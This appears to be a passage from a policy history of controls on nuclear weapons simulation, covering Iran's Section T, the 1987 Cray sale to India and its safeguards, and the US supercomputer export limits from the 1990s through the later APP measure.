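The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began breaking the deal's limits in 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped the monitoring that the deal had added to ordinary safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Any checks on compliance with Section T would have ended then too.

Private researchers continued to study published papers, the one method that needs no access. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024), in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, surveyed several hundred recent Iranian scientific papers and examined 157 closely. They concluded that Iran was probably breaking the ban on models by spreading weapons-related work among universities under academic cover. They chose the 157 because the papers dealt with potentially relevant technology, so the number is weak evidence of a violation. They acknowledge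 that cover stories about computer modelling are often hard to see through, and honest civilian research would produce many of the same papers. Albright had also been warning about breaches of Section T since 2017. The IAEA's case in 2011 was stronger because it included calculations for which the agency could find no innocent use.

The UN reimposed its sanctions in 2025, and Sullivan describes the deal as "effectively dead". The IAEA now reports on Iran under six older Security Council resolutions. The 2010 resolution is in some ways more useful to an inspector than Section T, because it requires Iran to give prompt access to all the sites, equipment, people and documents the agency requests, but it doesn't specifically ban simulation.

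In practice the inspectors can use almost none of these powers. They left Iran in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities, and later attempts to restore normal inspections failed. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA reported in June 2026, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, that it had recently had access to only one of Iran's declared nuclear sites, the Bushehr power plant. Before the first attacks it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, and it no longer knows where that uranium is.

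The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 to end the war and negotiate a lasting agreement within 60 days. CNN obtained a draft, though the White House disputed its accuracy. *Read the 14-point draft agreement between the US and Iran* (Treene, Liptak and Salem, 2026) reports that the draft renewed Iran's promise never to produce a nuclear weapon. US officials later read out a version under which Iran would, at a minimum, dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. *US Says Iran Agrees To Dilute Uranium Under Peace Deal* (AFP, 2026) does not mention any terms on computer models in that version.

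Fighting resumed about two weeks later, according to Iran's foreign minister. By November, negotiations had stalled over uranium because Washington demanded written guarantees that Iran would give up its stockpile and never resume enrichment (Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*). Iran was refusing to let inspectors back in while the war continued, according to Khaleej Times' *Insight — Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026).

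### Whether to name simulation again

Section T settled for Iran whether designing a bomb on a computer is banned, which the NPT leaves open. A single weapons code would have been a breach, whatever Iran intended to do with it. The ban had some value even without inspectors, because evidence of secret modelling tends to come from intelligence agencies, as it did in 2011. A government with such evidence could have accused Iran of breaking a specific promise.

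A future clause could do more if it gave the IAEA the job of checking compliance and defined what counts as a model of a nuclear explosive device. It could also require Iran to list the research groups that work on related physics and let inspectors interview their members. Inspectors still couldn't prove that no weapons code existed, but they could compare Iran's written statements with papers, purchases and intelligence, and a false statement is easier to expose than a hidden program. Getting Iran to agree would be hard, since it refused even to discuss its conventional military modelling in 2015 and this clause would cover that work.

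The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) suggests judging any new agreement by how much it lengthens Iran's path to a bomb and how quickly inspectors would notice a violation. A ban on simulation adds little by either measure while nobody outside Iran can verify where its uranium enriched to 60% is. American negotiators would do better to use their leverage on the uranium first.

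## India's Cray and the first safeguards on supercomputers

Almost thirty years before the nuclear deal with Iran, the United States sold the Indian government a supercomputer for weather forecasting and restricted who could use it and what they could run. The Iran deal, by contrast, banned a type of calculation but gave inspectors no way to monitor the computers that might do it.

The rules behind that sale grew out of competition with Japan. Cray Research, an American company, began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and Japanese firms entered the market in the early 1980s. In 1984 the two governments agreed to control exports together. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the US government, reports that for the first seven years the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines and controlled new models that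 exceeded 100 million FLOPS.

The US Commerce Department settled informally with the manufacturer, sale by sale, which safeguards the buyer had to accept, and it published no rules. According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), this Supercomputer Safeguard Plan covered exports to every country except the United States, Japan and Canada, so even sales to close allies such as Britain needed safeguards. American manufacturers found the decisions arbitrary and complained that Japan enforced the guidelines loosely, which let Japanese companies sell in markets closed to American ones.

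### The weather computer

India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. Officials said that one could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while a less powerful computer needed more than 150 hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (1986). By then, more than six of the ten days would have passed.

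Many officials in Washington disliked the idea of selling India a Cray. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union. The Americans first wanted to operate the machine themselves and make surprise inspections, which India rejected as an infringement of its sovereignty. By December 1986 they had reportedly dropped both demands. India was also considering a Japanese model, so Washington and Tokyo had to agree on rules for competing for the sale.

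India asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. Washington considered it too advanced and offered the single-processor X-MP/14. The two governments signed agreements on 9 October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington. The Los Angeles Times article *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million and reported that no other developing country had been cleared to buy this model.

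A month later a minister, Natwar Singh, told the Indian parliament that the X-MP/24 was "not considered releasable". He added that the two models used identical processors, according to Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987). If so, the X-MP/24's second processor could at most have doubled the speed, so a calculation that took a week on it would have taken no more than about two weeks on the smaller model. That delay is a serious problem for a weather forecaster, but a weapons designer can usually wait another week. The choice of model therefore did little to prevent weapons work, and preventing it depended mostly on the safeguards.

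Gandhi and President Reagan agreed to consult regularly so that later exports would keep up with scientific advances. Gandhi also said that India had "no intention of producing nuclear weapons unless constrained to do so", according to the transcript at the Reagan Library (1987). In August 1988 the government told parliament that it had completed the arrangements for the purchase, as Rajya Sabha's *XMP-14 Super Computer* (1988) records.

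### Watching what the computer did

*High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) divides safeguards on supercomputers into hard and soft controls. Hard controls were meant to make misuse difficult. The supplier or its government decided who could enter the computer room, who got a password and which programs could run, and the machine had no connection to outside networks. Soft controls were meant to reveal misuse afterwards. The computer logged each program's use of the processor and data storage, and someone had to inspect the logs every day.

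Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports that India's weather computer remained under direct American security until 1994. A writer in Geospatial World recalls a "US-appointed gatekeeper" who monitored visitors and what they were processing. India's space agency needed 12 to 18 hours to process one airborne radar image on its own mainframe, but the gatekeeper effectively ruled out using the Cray.

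In May 1992 the *Times of India* complained that "American highhandedness" had kept out aeronautical engineers who needed the machine for urgent calculations on a fighter aircraft and missiles. According to *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), Cray cited the complaint as proof that its safeguards worked. The complaint is fairly good evidence, because the newspaper had no wish to help Cray, but it shows only that the guards turned away people who asked. Someone with permission to use the machine could still have run a program for another purpose.

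The logs were meant to help inspectors catch this. If a forecasting program ran for five hours every morning and used about the same amount of memory each time, another program that ran for 40 hours over a weekend would stand out, and the inspector could ask what it was. But a user could avoid notice by splitting the work into pieces that looked like ordinary research jobs. Goodman, Levin and colleagues accept that logs can't identify the problem a program is solving, although they give a general idea of how people are using a machine.

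They nevertheless proposed relying on logs in Russia after the Cold War. Their paper came out of a joint project of the US and Russian academies of sciences, and one of its authors, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Western systems managers would at first collect the logs on site, and later the computers would send them automatically to monitors elsewhere, for example by satellite. If Russia kept its promises, it would receive more processors and memory each year, and the hard controls would be relaxed before the soft ones. The hope of upgrades would give Russian scientists a reason to guard the machine themselves.

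The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) was more cautious. It considered end-use controls most effective against someone moving a computer to another site. It advised against them where violations would be hard to detect or strong deterrence was necessary. A nuclear weapons calculation on a weather computer seems to meet both conditions. The subpanel also thought inspections worked best without advance notice, but the United States had reportedly given up unannounced inspections in India. The gatekeeper may have partly made up for this.

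### Why control was possible

Supervision was practical because there were so few machines. In the early 1990s, Cray had just over 300 of its main models installed worldwide, plus nearly 100 of a smaller one. They were too large to move secretly, and the manufacturer could identify each by its serial number. Buyers also depended on the manufacturer for maintenance, often for as long as they owned the machine, so it could withdraw its engineers if a buyer broke its promises.

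Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart found few cases in which a country of concern had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. They judged the controls effective "beyond reasonable expectations".

Cheap processors removed these advantages. In 1991 the National Academies subpanel expected desktop computers to pass 100 million FLOPS within the year, which would have raised the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about four people working 40-hour weeks. Guarding 300 computers this way would take some 1,300 people, and guarding 30,000 would take about 126,000.

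### Defining a supercomputer

As ordinary computers got faster, it also became harder to say which machines the rules covered. Manufacturers wanted a published definition, and in 1988 Congress told the Commerce Department to produce one.

| Date | What counted as a supercomputer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From 1984 | About ten listed machines, and new ones above 100 million FLOPS | Unpublished arrangement with Japan |
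| December 1988 | 160 million FLOPS | US proposal |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 or 300 million FLOPS, with stricter safeguards at each lower level of trust | US proposal |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Agreement with Japan |

The 160 million figure was the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, which was more than ten years old by then. The 1990 proposal would have required export licences for computers above 100 million FLOPS. Special safeguards would have started at 300 million for 23 allies and 150 million for most other countries, while the Soviet bloc would have remained under an embargo. Markoff (1990) reported in *U.S. Supercomputer Makers Challenge Export Proposal* that IBM objected because most of its large commercial computers would have counted as supercomputers.

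The industry suggested a limit that would rise automatically. Officials would take the average peak speed of the two fastest computers on the market, and require a security plan for any computer faster than 25% of that average for Western industrial countries, or 10% for others. If the average were 4 billion FLOPS, the limits would be 1 billion and 400 million. This would have kept the rules up to date, but a machine powerful enough for weapons work would have become easier to buy each time someone built a faster one.

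The 1991 agreement with Japan replaced the list of machines with a single speed threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS were roughly equivalent to millions of FLOPS, but the measure also counted other kinds of arithmetic and adjusted for the length of the numbers. The safeguards depended on the buyer's country. The United States and Japan applied none to each other, allies such as Britain and France faced minimal ones, and Iran could expect a refusal. States that had not signed the NPT, including India, faced strict safeguards. Each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications.

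The White House presented the agreement as a tightening of controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*. But exporters were pleased at first because it freed some machines from controls, including one of Cray's. By 1993 the limit covered engineers' desktop workstations, and the United States raised it to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out.

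### The second Cray and PARAM

India had meanwhile ordered another Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The company built the $10 million machine in about 1990, but the US government spent two years arguing over how to prevent its use for weapons and missiles. Washington proposed stationing Cray staff at the institute. A research institute is harder to supervise than a weather centre because many people run many different programs, so there is no regular pattern to check the logs against.

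An article in The Washington Post argued for refusing the sale. Researchers at the institute were studying stresses on rocket bodies and supersonic combustion, and India was developing missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. Cray couldn't find another buyer for the ageing design, so the machine stayed on the factory floor in Wisconsin, where engineers used it to test spare parts.

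By then India had its own computer, PARAM. Auerbach reports that the government, tired of the licensing disputes, gave its scientists $10 million to develop one, and that they succeeded within three years. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in Pune built it by linking as many as 256 transputers, small British processors designed to be connected to one another. Manufacturers had made more than a million transputers, and Goodman, Levin and colleagues considered them very hard to control.

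The basic Cray cost $10 million and a PARAM $350,000. PARAM had 14 buyers by March 1993, including universities in Britain, Canada and Germany. The collapse of the institute's order three months earlier can't have prompted India to build PARAM, since the machine was already on sale abroad. The longer dispute over the weather computer is a more likely cause.

Auerbach wrote that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, which seems too high. If that Cray was at least as fast as the old Cray-1, PARAM would have needed a speed of about 4.5 billion FLOPS, but Down To Earth later gave the latest model's speed as 2 billion. Peak speeds also overstate what machines of this type can do, because each processor has to exchange results with the others. Goodman, Levin and colleagues warned that the software to manage this was harder to develop than the hardware.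 GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony by the audit office of the US Congress, said in 1998 that the capabilities of India's computers were believed to be limited.

### Whether the refusals slowed India's weapons programme

India's 1974 nuclear test came before Cray had sold a supercomputer, so the country could design a simple device without one. By its next tests, in May 1998, it had several other sources of computing power. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, home of India's bomb programme, had built its own parallel machine, and so had a defence research group. The American guards had left the weather computer in 1994. In 1996 the American company Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the Bangalore institute that had failed to get its Cray, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

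No public record shows which of these computers, if any, the weapons designers used. Politics explains the timing of the tests better than computing does. Mistry describes how earlier governments had held back from testing. The BJP, a Hindu nationalist party, took office in March 1998 and authorised the tests within two months.

The effect on missile and aircraft research is better documented, because engineers in those fields were turned away from the weather computer and had to look for alternatives. This probably delayed their work by a few years at most. When Washington tightened its rules again in February 1998, a source at C-DAC told Business Standard that the change would hurt defence users and the development of advanced technology, so PARAM evidently hadn't met all of those users' needs.

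The tests also gave India the simulation data it had said it wanted, and its tone on the test ban treaty changed. In September 1998 Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the United Nations that India was ready to bring talks on joining to a "successful conclusion". This may have been partly because India could now check its codes against several tests instead of one, although it was also under pressure from sanctions. India didn't sign the treaty, but it hasn't tested again.

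The refusals had a clearer effect on Indian computing. C-DAC now helps run the National Supercomputing Mission, which the government started in 2015 with a budget of 45 billion rupees to make the country more self-reliant, according to PIB's *NSM Empowers Next-Gen Talent with 26,000 Trained in HPC and AI* (2025). The results are modest by world standards. C-DAC's fastest machine ranked 136th on the TOP500 list in November 2024, at 8.5 petaflops, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India, while El Capitan was about 200 times as fast.

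Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought that PARAM vindicated the refusals. He argued that a country's ability to make a weak weapon was no reason to sell it a strong one. This is reasonable if the Cray would have been much better than anything India could build, but by 1993 the X-MP design was 11 years old. The sale would also have given the United States some control over how the institute used its computer, whereas India could use PARAM in its nuclear programme without asking anyone and export it on its own terms. Two of the first 14 buyers were research institutes in Russia.

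## American computers in Russia and China, and the speed limits of the 1990s

In September 1993, nine months after India gave up on its second Cray, the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. Johnston writes that computer makers had lobbied hard for looser rules during the 1992 election campaign, and that Clinton had significant support from high-technology firms in California. Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official, told Congress that looser controls were a "prescription for proliferation".

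The limit rose only to 1,500 MTOPS at first. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Japan, protesting that Washington had acted alone, would accept no higher limit. Johnston credits lobbying by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), then a separate part of the US government, and both explanations may be right.

The industry still wasn't satisfied. Sun Microsystems told Congress in 1994 that its products had an average life of only 18 months, so a long licence review could take up much of the time it had to sell them. The Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, estimated that the remaining controls cost American companies $640 million in sales.

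### Four tiers of countries

In October 1995 the administration announced a much bigger change, which took effect in January 1996. It sorted countries into four tiers according to their weapons programmes, export controls and relations with the United States.

| Tier | Countries | Speed above which a sale needed a licence in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia, New Zealand | No limit |
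| 2 | South America, South Korea, much of South-East Asia, parts of central Europe, South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and 45 others | 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | Virtually all sales banned |

The administration also left it to the seller to decide whether a buyer in Russia or China was civilian. If the seller judged that it was, it could ship a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the government issued 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

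Officials had relied heavily on the 1995 Stanford study, which also praised the Cold War controls on supercomputers. The study concluded that governments could no longer control machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and that by 1997 they would be unable to control machines of 7,000 MTOPS. Its reasoning was that after a model had been on open sale for two years, owners would start replacing it and the manufacturer would lose track of the old machines.

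GAO objected that the researchers had no data to support this and had never estimated what stricter enforcement would cost. The government had also asked them to assess what countries such as China could do with the computers. They hadn't done so, and the lead researcher said this was because nobody systematically collected the necessary information. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered some information on how such countries could use fast computers for nuclear weapons, but the officials who set the limits didn't use it. Those officials also couldn't explain why they had chosen a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when, according to their own study, computers of 4,000 MTOPS couldn't be controlled.

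The Commerce Department replied that the old policy was "a relic of the Cold War" and that many military programs ran well enough on machines whose export nobody could control. GAO was right that the evidence was thin, but the researchers' forecast of how quickly fast computers would spread was, if anything, too cautious.

### Sales to Russian weapons laboratories

Russia's weapons laboratories, like the American ones, had to maintain their warheads without nuclear tests, but their computers were much slower. In November 1995 Convex, a subsidiary of Hewlett-Packard, applied for licences to sell three machines to the two main laboratories, Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16. The Wisconsin Project revealed the plan in the *New York Times* in February 1996. IBM apparently learned of its rival's applications from the article and soon applied to sell a computer to Arzamas-16. These details come from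 the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*.

IBM's machine ran at only 780 MTOPS, but the laboratory could have raised it to 7,000 or more by adding processors. By then Convex was proposing a model that ran at 35,000 MTOPS, at least ten times as fast as any computer in Russia. The Russian atomic energy ministry had said that it wanted supercomputers to model the environment. In September 1996 the minister, Viktor Mikhaylov, admitted in a letter to the US Energy Secretary that the fastest machine would help to "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear weapons.

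The White House blocked the sales in October. The departments of Defense and Energy had opposed both the Convex and the IBM applications, and the State Department and ACDA had opposed Convex's. The Commerce Department took no position on either. It then returned the applications to the companies, saying it couldn't get enough information from Russia about how the laboratories would use the computers.

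By then American computers had reached Chelyabinsk-70. In September Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, had sent the laboratory four servers worth $650,000 without applying for a licence, according to Diamond's *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (1997). The buyer had said they were for modelling radioactive pollution. The company checked the name against the government's list of banned customers and didn't find it. Russia put the combined speed of the four machines at more than 4,400 MTOPS. According to Johnston, GAO later calculated that the laboratory could get 9,000 MTOPS, and possibly 14,000, by linking them into one system.

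Arzamas-16 obtained an even faster machine, an IBM system that ran at 10,000 MTOPS, about 13 times the speed of the one Washington had refused it. The system cost $7 million, and a European middleman reportedly arranged the sale.

The US government learned of these purchases because Mikhaylov announced them at a press conference in January 1997, saying that Russia would use the computers to simulate nuclear explosions. Gary Milhollin, the Wisconsin Project's director, told Congress that without this boast the United States probably still wouldn't have known. He called the new rules a "dishonor system" in which an exporter made money by not looking too closely.

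The head of Silicon Graphics admitted "serious judgmental errors" but said his company hadn't known that its customer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, was a weapons laboratory. This was a poor excuse, since the institute described its weapons work on its website and the Commerce Department had listed it in a 1995 handbook for exporters. Still, the government hadn't made it easy to identify such customers. Until June 1997 the Commerce Department had publicly named only two foreign organisations, one in Israel and one in India, as weapons risks. It then added 13 more, in China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, according to Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*. A senior official, William Reinsch, said that publishing names could expose intelligence sources.

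IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations of export law and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million, which was $1.5 million more than the price of the system. The United States wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiation Russia moved them in October 1999 to a new commercial computing centre in Sarov, the town where the laboratory is. McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 machines, while GAO counts 17. In January 1998 the Justice Department was still investigating Silicon Graphics.

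Russia had a reasonable argument for buying computers. Like the United States, it had just accepted the test ban and wanted to maintain its warheads by simulation. American officials had met Russian experts four times to discuss keeping warheads safe and reliable under the treaty, although they offered no supercomputers or classified information. But a laboratory could use the same computers to design new weapons, and a seller had no way to prevent this while allowing maintenance. A Russian news agency had reported that scientists at Arzamas-16 were still using simulations to design new weapons.

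### Computers in China

China bought more machines than Russia, but at lower prices. Reinsch told Congress that between January 1996 and March 1997 American companies had exported 46 high-performance computers to China, worth a total of $17.5 million, and eight to Russia, worth $19 million. GAO later counted 77 exports to China by September 1997, none with an individual licence.

In the clearest violation, a Sun Microsystems distributor in Hong Kong sold a computer that ended up at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, which McLoughlin and Fergusson describe as a weapons research centre run by the Chinese army. American officials found out, and the machine came back to the United States in November 1997.

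Critics also worried that buyers would upgrade exported computers past the limit. Johnston cites reports from June 1997 that China had bought hundreds of computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the limit of 2,000, and had then added circuit boards that took them well above it. When GAO asked government agencies about this in 1998, they gave it no evidence that any country of concern had illegally upgraded an exported machine. Many computers of that period were designed to take extra processors without the manufacturer's help, so an upgrade would have been easy to make and hard for outsiders to notice. The Chinese government said it used American computers for weather forecasting, earthquake research and other science.

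### What the 1997 law achieved

Congress responded by no longer leaving companies to decide which buyers they could sell to. In June 1997 the House voted 332 to 88 for tighter rules sponsored by Floyd Spence, a Republican, and Ron Dellums, a Democrat. The Senate preferred to commission a study, and the White House threatened a veto but then withdrew the threat. The defence authorisation act that Clinton signed on 18 November included the House version.

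Under the act, a company had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and ACDA had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the company needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check every such computer after delivery.

GAO examined the results in 1999. Between February 1998 and March 1999, companies submitted 938 notices, and the agencies let 828 of the sales go ahead. Nine notices were incomplete. The agencies objected to the other 101, which then became licence applications. The government approved 16 of these, refused six and returned 79 without a decision, which in practice stopped those sales. The law therefore blocked at most 85 of the 938 sales, or about 9%. Its real effect was smaller, because some customers had cancelled their orders anyway and some exporters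 substituted a computer below 2,000 MTOPS.

Nine of the 101 objections concerned buyers that had already received a high-performance computer without a licence. Four of the nine cases were in India, which the United States had put under sanctions after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. The other five, in China and Israel, are better evidence that officials noticed risks the companies had missed, because officials suspected that a university or telecommunications company had links to military or weapons work that an American salesman could hardly have known about.

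The checks after delivery went less well. In the law's first year, companies exported 390 computers that needed one, and the Commerce Department had checked 104 of them. Of the 286 it had not checked, 187 were in China, which had refused all such visits until June 1998. The agreement China made that month didn't cover computers delivered earlier or many of those delivered later. The department considered it futile to ask for access to the excluded computers.

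All 104 completed checks were favourable. Another check, still under way, had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

A favourable check proved little about how a computer was being used. Inspectors noted the serial number and address, asked who could use the machine remotely, and looked for signs of military ownership or of security too strict for an ordinary business. This could reveal that a computer had been moved to another site. But the inspectors had no specialist training in computers, and Energy Department scientists told GAO that it was easy to conceal what a machine was doing. Experts would have had to go through its internal records to find out. American guards had once watched the users of India's Cray every day, but by 1998 the Commerce Department no longer reviewed computer logs or monitored any machine remotely.

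Even friendly governments kept American inspectors out. Britain, France and Germany did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. By January 2002 the department had a backlog of about 700 visits, including many to computers that had since become too slow to fall under export controls.

In 1998, GAO also found a weakness in the records that companies sent to the government. One manufacturer listed its resellers instead of the final users and gave the purpose of several computers as "resale", so the government didn't have the names of the buyers its inspectors would need to visit.

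### How much computing a weapon needs

In 1998 the House set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American companies and laboratories had let sensitive technology reach China. In a declassified report published in May 1999, the committee accepted that a designer didn't need a high-performance computer to produce a nuclear warhead, but judged that China had been using such machines in its nuclear weapons work.

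The committee concentrated on computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS, the range that China was buying. It thought they could help scientists use two-dimensional models to estimate the effects of modest changes to a tested warhead, although it admitted that the computers' precise value was unclear. It most feared that they might let China exploit, without further testing, design information that the committee said China had stolen from the United States.

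The committee estimated that a complete three-dimensional model needed a million MTOPS or more. The fastest American computers exported to China, two machines approved in 1998, ran at little more than 10,000. A calculation that took one day on a million-MTOPS machine would have taken about 100 days on one of these, and 500 days at 2,000 MTOPS, assuming the slower computer had enough memory to run it. A laboratory might wait 100 days for one result, but not for each of the hundreds of runs needed to estimate uncertainty.

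The Stanford researchers' estimates of the necessary speed, reproduced by McLoughlin and Fergusson, were lower. They put the requirement at roughly 10,000 to 21,000 MTOPS for simulating nuclear blasts and 46,000 to 76,000 for three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons. The highest of these is less than a tenth of the committee's figure. The difference probably comes from how complete a model each group had in mind. The Stanford figures also describe computers that American scientists were using, and a foreign designer might manage with a slower machine and wait longer for results.

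The Energy Department completed a study in June 1998, two and a half years after the limits had changed. According to GAO, the study concluded that the value of a fast computer depends on how complex the weapon is and, even more, on whether the designers have good test data. A country building its first nuclear weapons would probably make simple ones, for which personal computers are adequate. India and Pakistan might benefit from machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had just collected data from their tests. Russia would gain less because it had tested so much, although faster computers could increase its confidence in its weapons. China stood to gain the most, particularly under a test ban.

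These findings support one of the main arguments against the limits. The first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, and an ordinary desktop computer now has more than enough power to design a crude one. A state that wants such a bomb lacks nuclear material, tested codes and the data to check them against. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2001 that controls on software were more reliable than controls on speed.

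This argument is weaker for China, which had its own codes and data from about 45 tests. If the Cox committee was right that China had also acquired secret American information, computing power may have been one of the few things it still lacked. A speed limit made most sense against a country in that position. It made little sense for India and Pakistan, since at least half of the useful range the Energy Department identified lay below or close to the 2,000 MTOPS limit.

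In early 2000, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Lawrence Livermore National Lab what would happen if the United States stopped controlling exports of computers between 2,000 and 40,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. In its *Response to Senate Armed Services Committee Request for Information* (2000), sent on 10 February, the laboratory discussed the speeds that weapons design software needs. It considered how useful the available hardware, from desktop computers to the largest supercomputers, would be to a weapons designer, and whether anyone could still control it. It also discussed how clusters built from ordinary commercial parts, a newer method, affected export controls.

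### Why the limits failed

The Clinton administration had raised the limits again nine days before Livermore answered. Between July 1999 and January 2002, the Clinton and Bush administrations raised the limits for tier 3 countries five times.

| Announced | Limit for military users (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian users (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
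| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years. By August 2000 it was above the speeds the Stanford researchers had given for simulating nuclear blasts, and by January 2001 above their range for three-dimensional weapons modelling. A company still needed a licence if it knew its customer was a weapons laboratory, but the computer's speed no longer alerted anyone to the sale.

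Officials based these limits on what manufacturers were about to sell. GAO told the Senate in February 2000 that officials had set the 1999 limits using the expected speeds of computers with four and eight Intel processors, due on the market that July. The limit of 190,000 MTOPS was reportedly based on a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. Each Itanium ran at 6,500 MTOPS, so a single chip in 2002 had more than three times the speed at which a computer needed a licence for military buyers in 1996.

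GAO complained mainly that the government had never said which military uses it wanted to prevent, or at what speeds. In his 1999 report to Congress, the president admitted that computers below the new limits had important military uses and argued only that they were too widely available to control. GAO couldn't test this claim because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". In 1998 it had found that most fast computers on sale abroad came from American companies or their subsidiaries, and that Japan and Germany had similar controls. Russia had reportedly never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. Washington therefore still had some power over the supply of complete machines in the late 1990s.

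Export controls were much looser on parts than on complete computers. By early 2000 companies could sell processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS to civilian buyers in Russia and China without a licence, and other key components were also generally free of controls. In April 1998 Los Alamos had shown what a buyer could do with such parts. In four days, and for $150,000, its staff linked 70 ordinary processors into a computer called Avalon. It was rated at about 38,000 MTOPS, nearly four times the speed of the $7 million system that Arzamas-16 had bought less than two years earlier.

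Avalon's rating overstated what it could do. Programs on parallel computers then typically achieved only 10 to 20% of the theoretical speed, which for Avalon would have meant about 3,800 to 7,600 MTOPS. Experts from government and industry who met in October 1997 thought that a hostile state that assembled such a cluster would need several years to write software that made full use of it. GAO noted that free operating software was on the Internet, but that a weapons designer would also need specialised programs. These were good reasons to think that clusters would help slowly at first. They didn't justify the limits, because a laboratory that already had weapons codes could adapt them, and the IBM system in Russia was a parallel machine too.

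Single computers then caught up as well. McLoughlin and Fergusson put a new desktop in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which covers the upper half of the range that had alarmed the Cox committee five years earlier. One desktop could now match the nominal speed of the Arzamas-16 system.

By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had all recommended abandoning MTOPS. GAO objected that the measure did not account for how quickly a computer fetches numbers from memory or how well its processors communicate. The think tank believed no single number could work and wanted to end the controls altogether. President Clinton took a similar view in his last days in office, but the 1997 law prevented him from acting on it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law.

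### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement through which several dozen countries coordinate their export controls, kept a speed limit but adopted a new measure of speed, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The old measure, MTOPS, mixed different kinds of arithmetic, while APP counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long (double precision or better).

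The calculation multiplies each processor's peak speed, R, by a weight, W, and adds up the results:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … for every processor in the computer

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies a single instruction to a long list of numbers, as the old Crays did. It is 0.3 for any other processor. Ordinary processors get the lower weight because they usually achieve a smaller share of their peak speed on scientific programs.

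Suppose a computer has 1,000 ordinary processors, each with a peak of 10 gigaflops. Their combined peak is 10 teraflops, and multiplying by 0.3 gives an APP of 3 weighted teraflops. With 1,000 vector processors of the same speed, the APP would be 9.

This was a better guide to what a machine could do for a weapons laboratory, but it did not address clusters that buyers assembled after delivery. The limit also had to rise as processors improved. During his first term, Obama told Congress in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Regarding High-Performance Computer Export Controls* that the level under the 1997 law would be 3.0 weighted teraflops, the same as the score of the 1,000-processor machine above. Governments have raised their APP limits several times since.

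APP also doesn't count arithmetic on shorter numbers, so a chip that does AI calculations very quickly can have a low score. The current American chip rules therefore use a different measure, Total Processing Performance, which includes this arithmetic.

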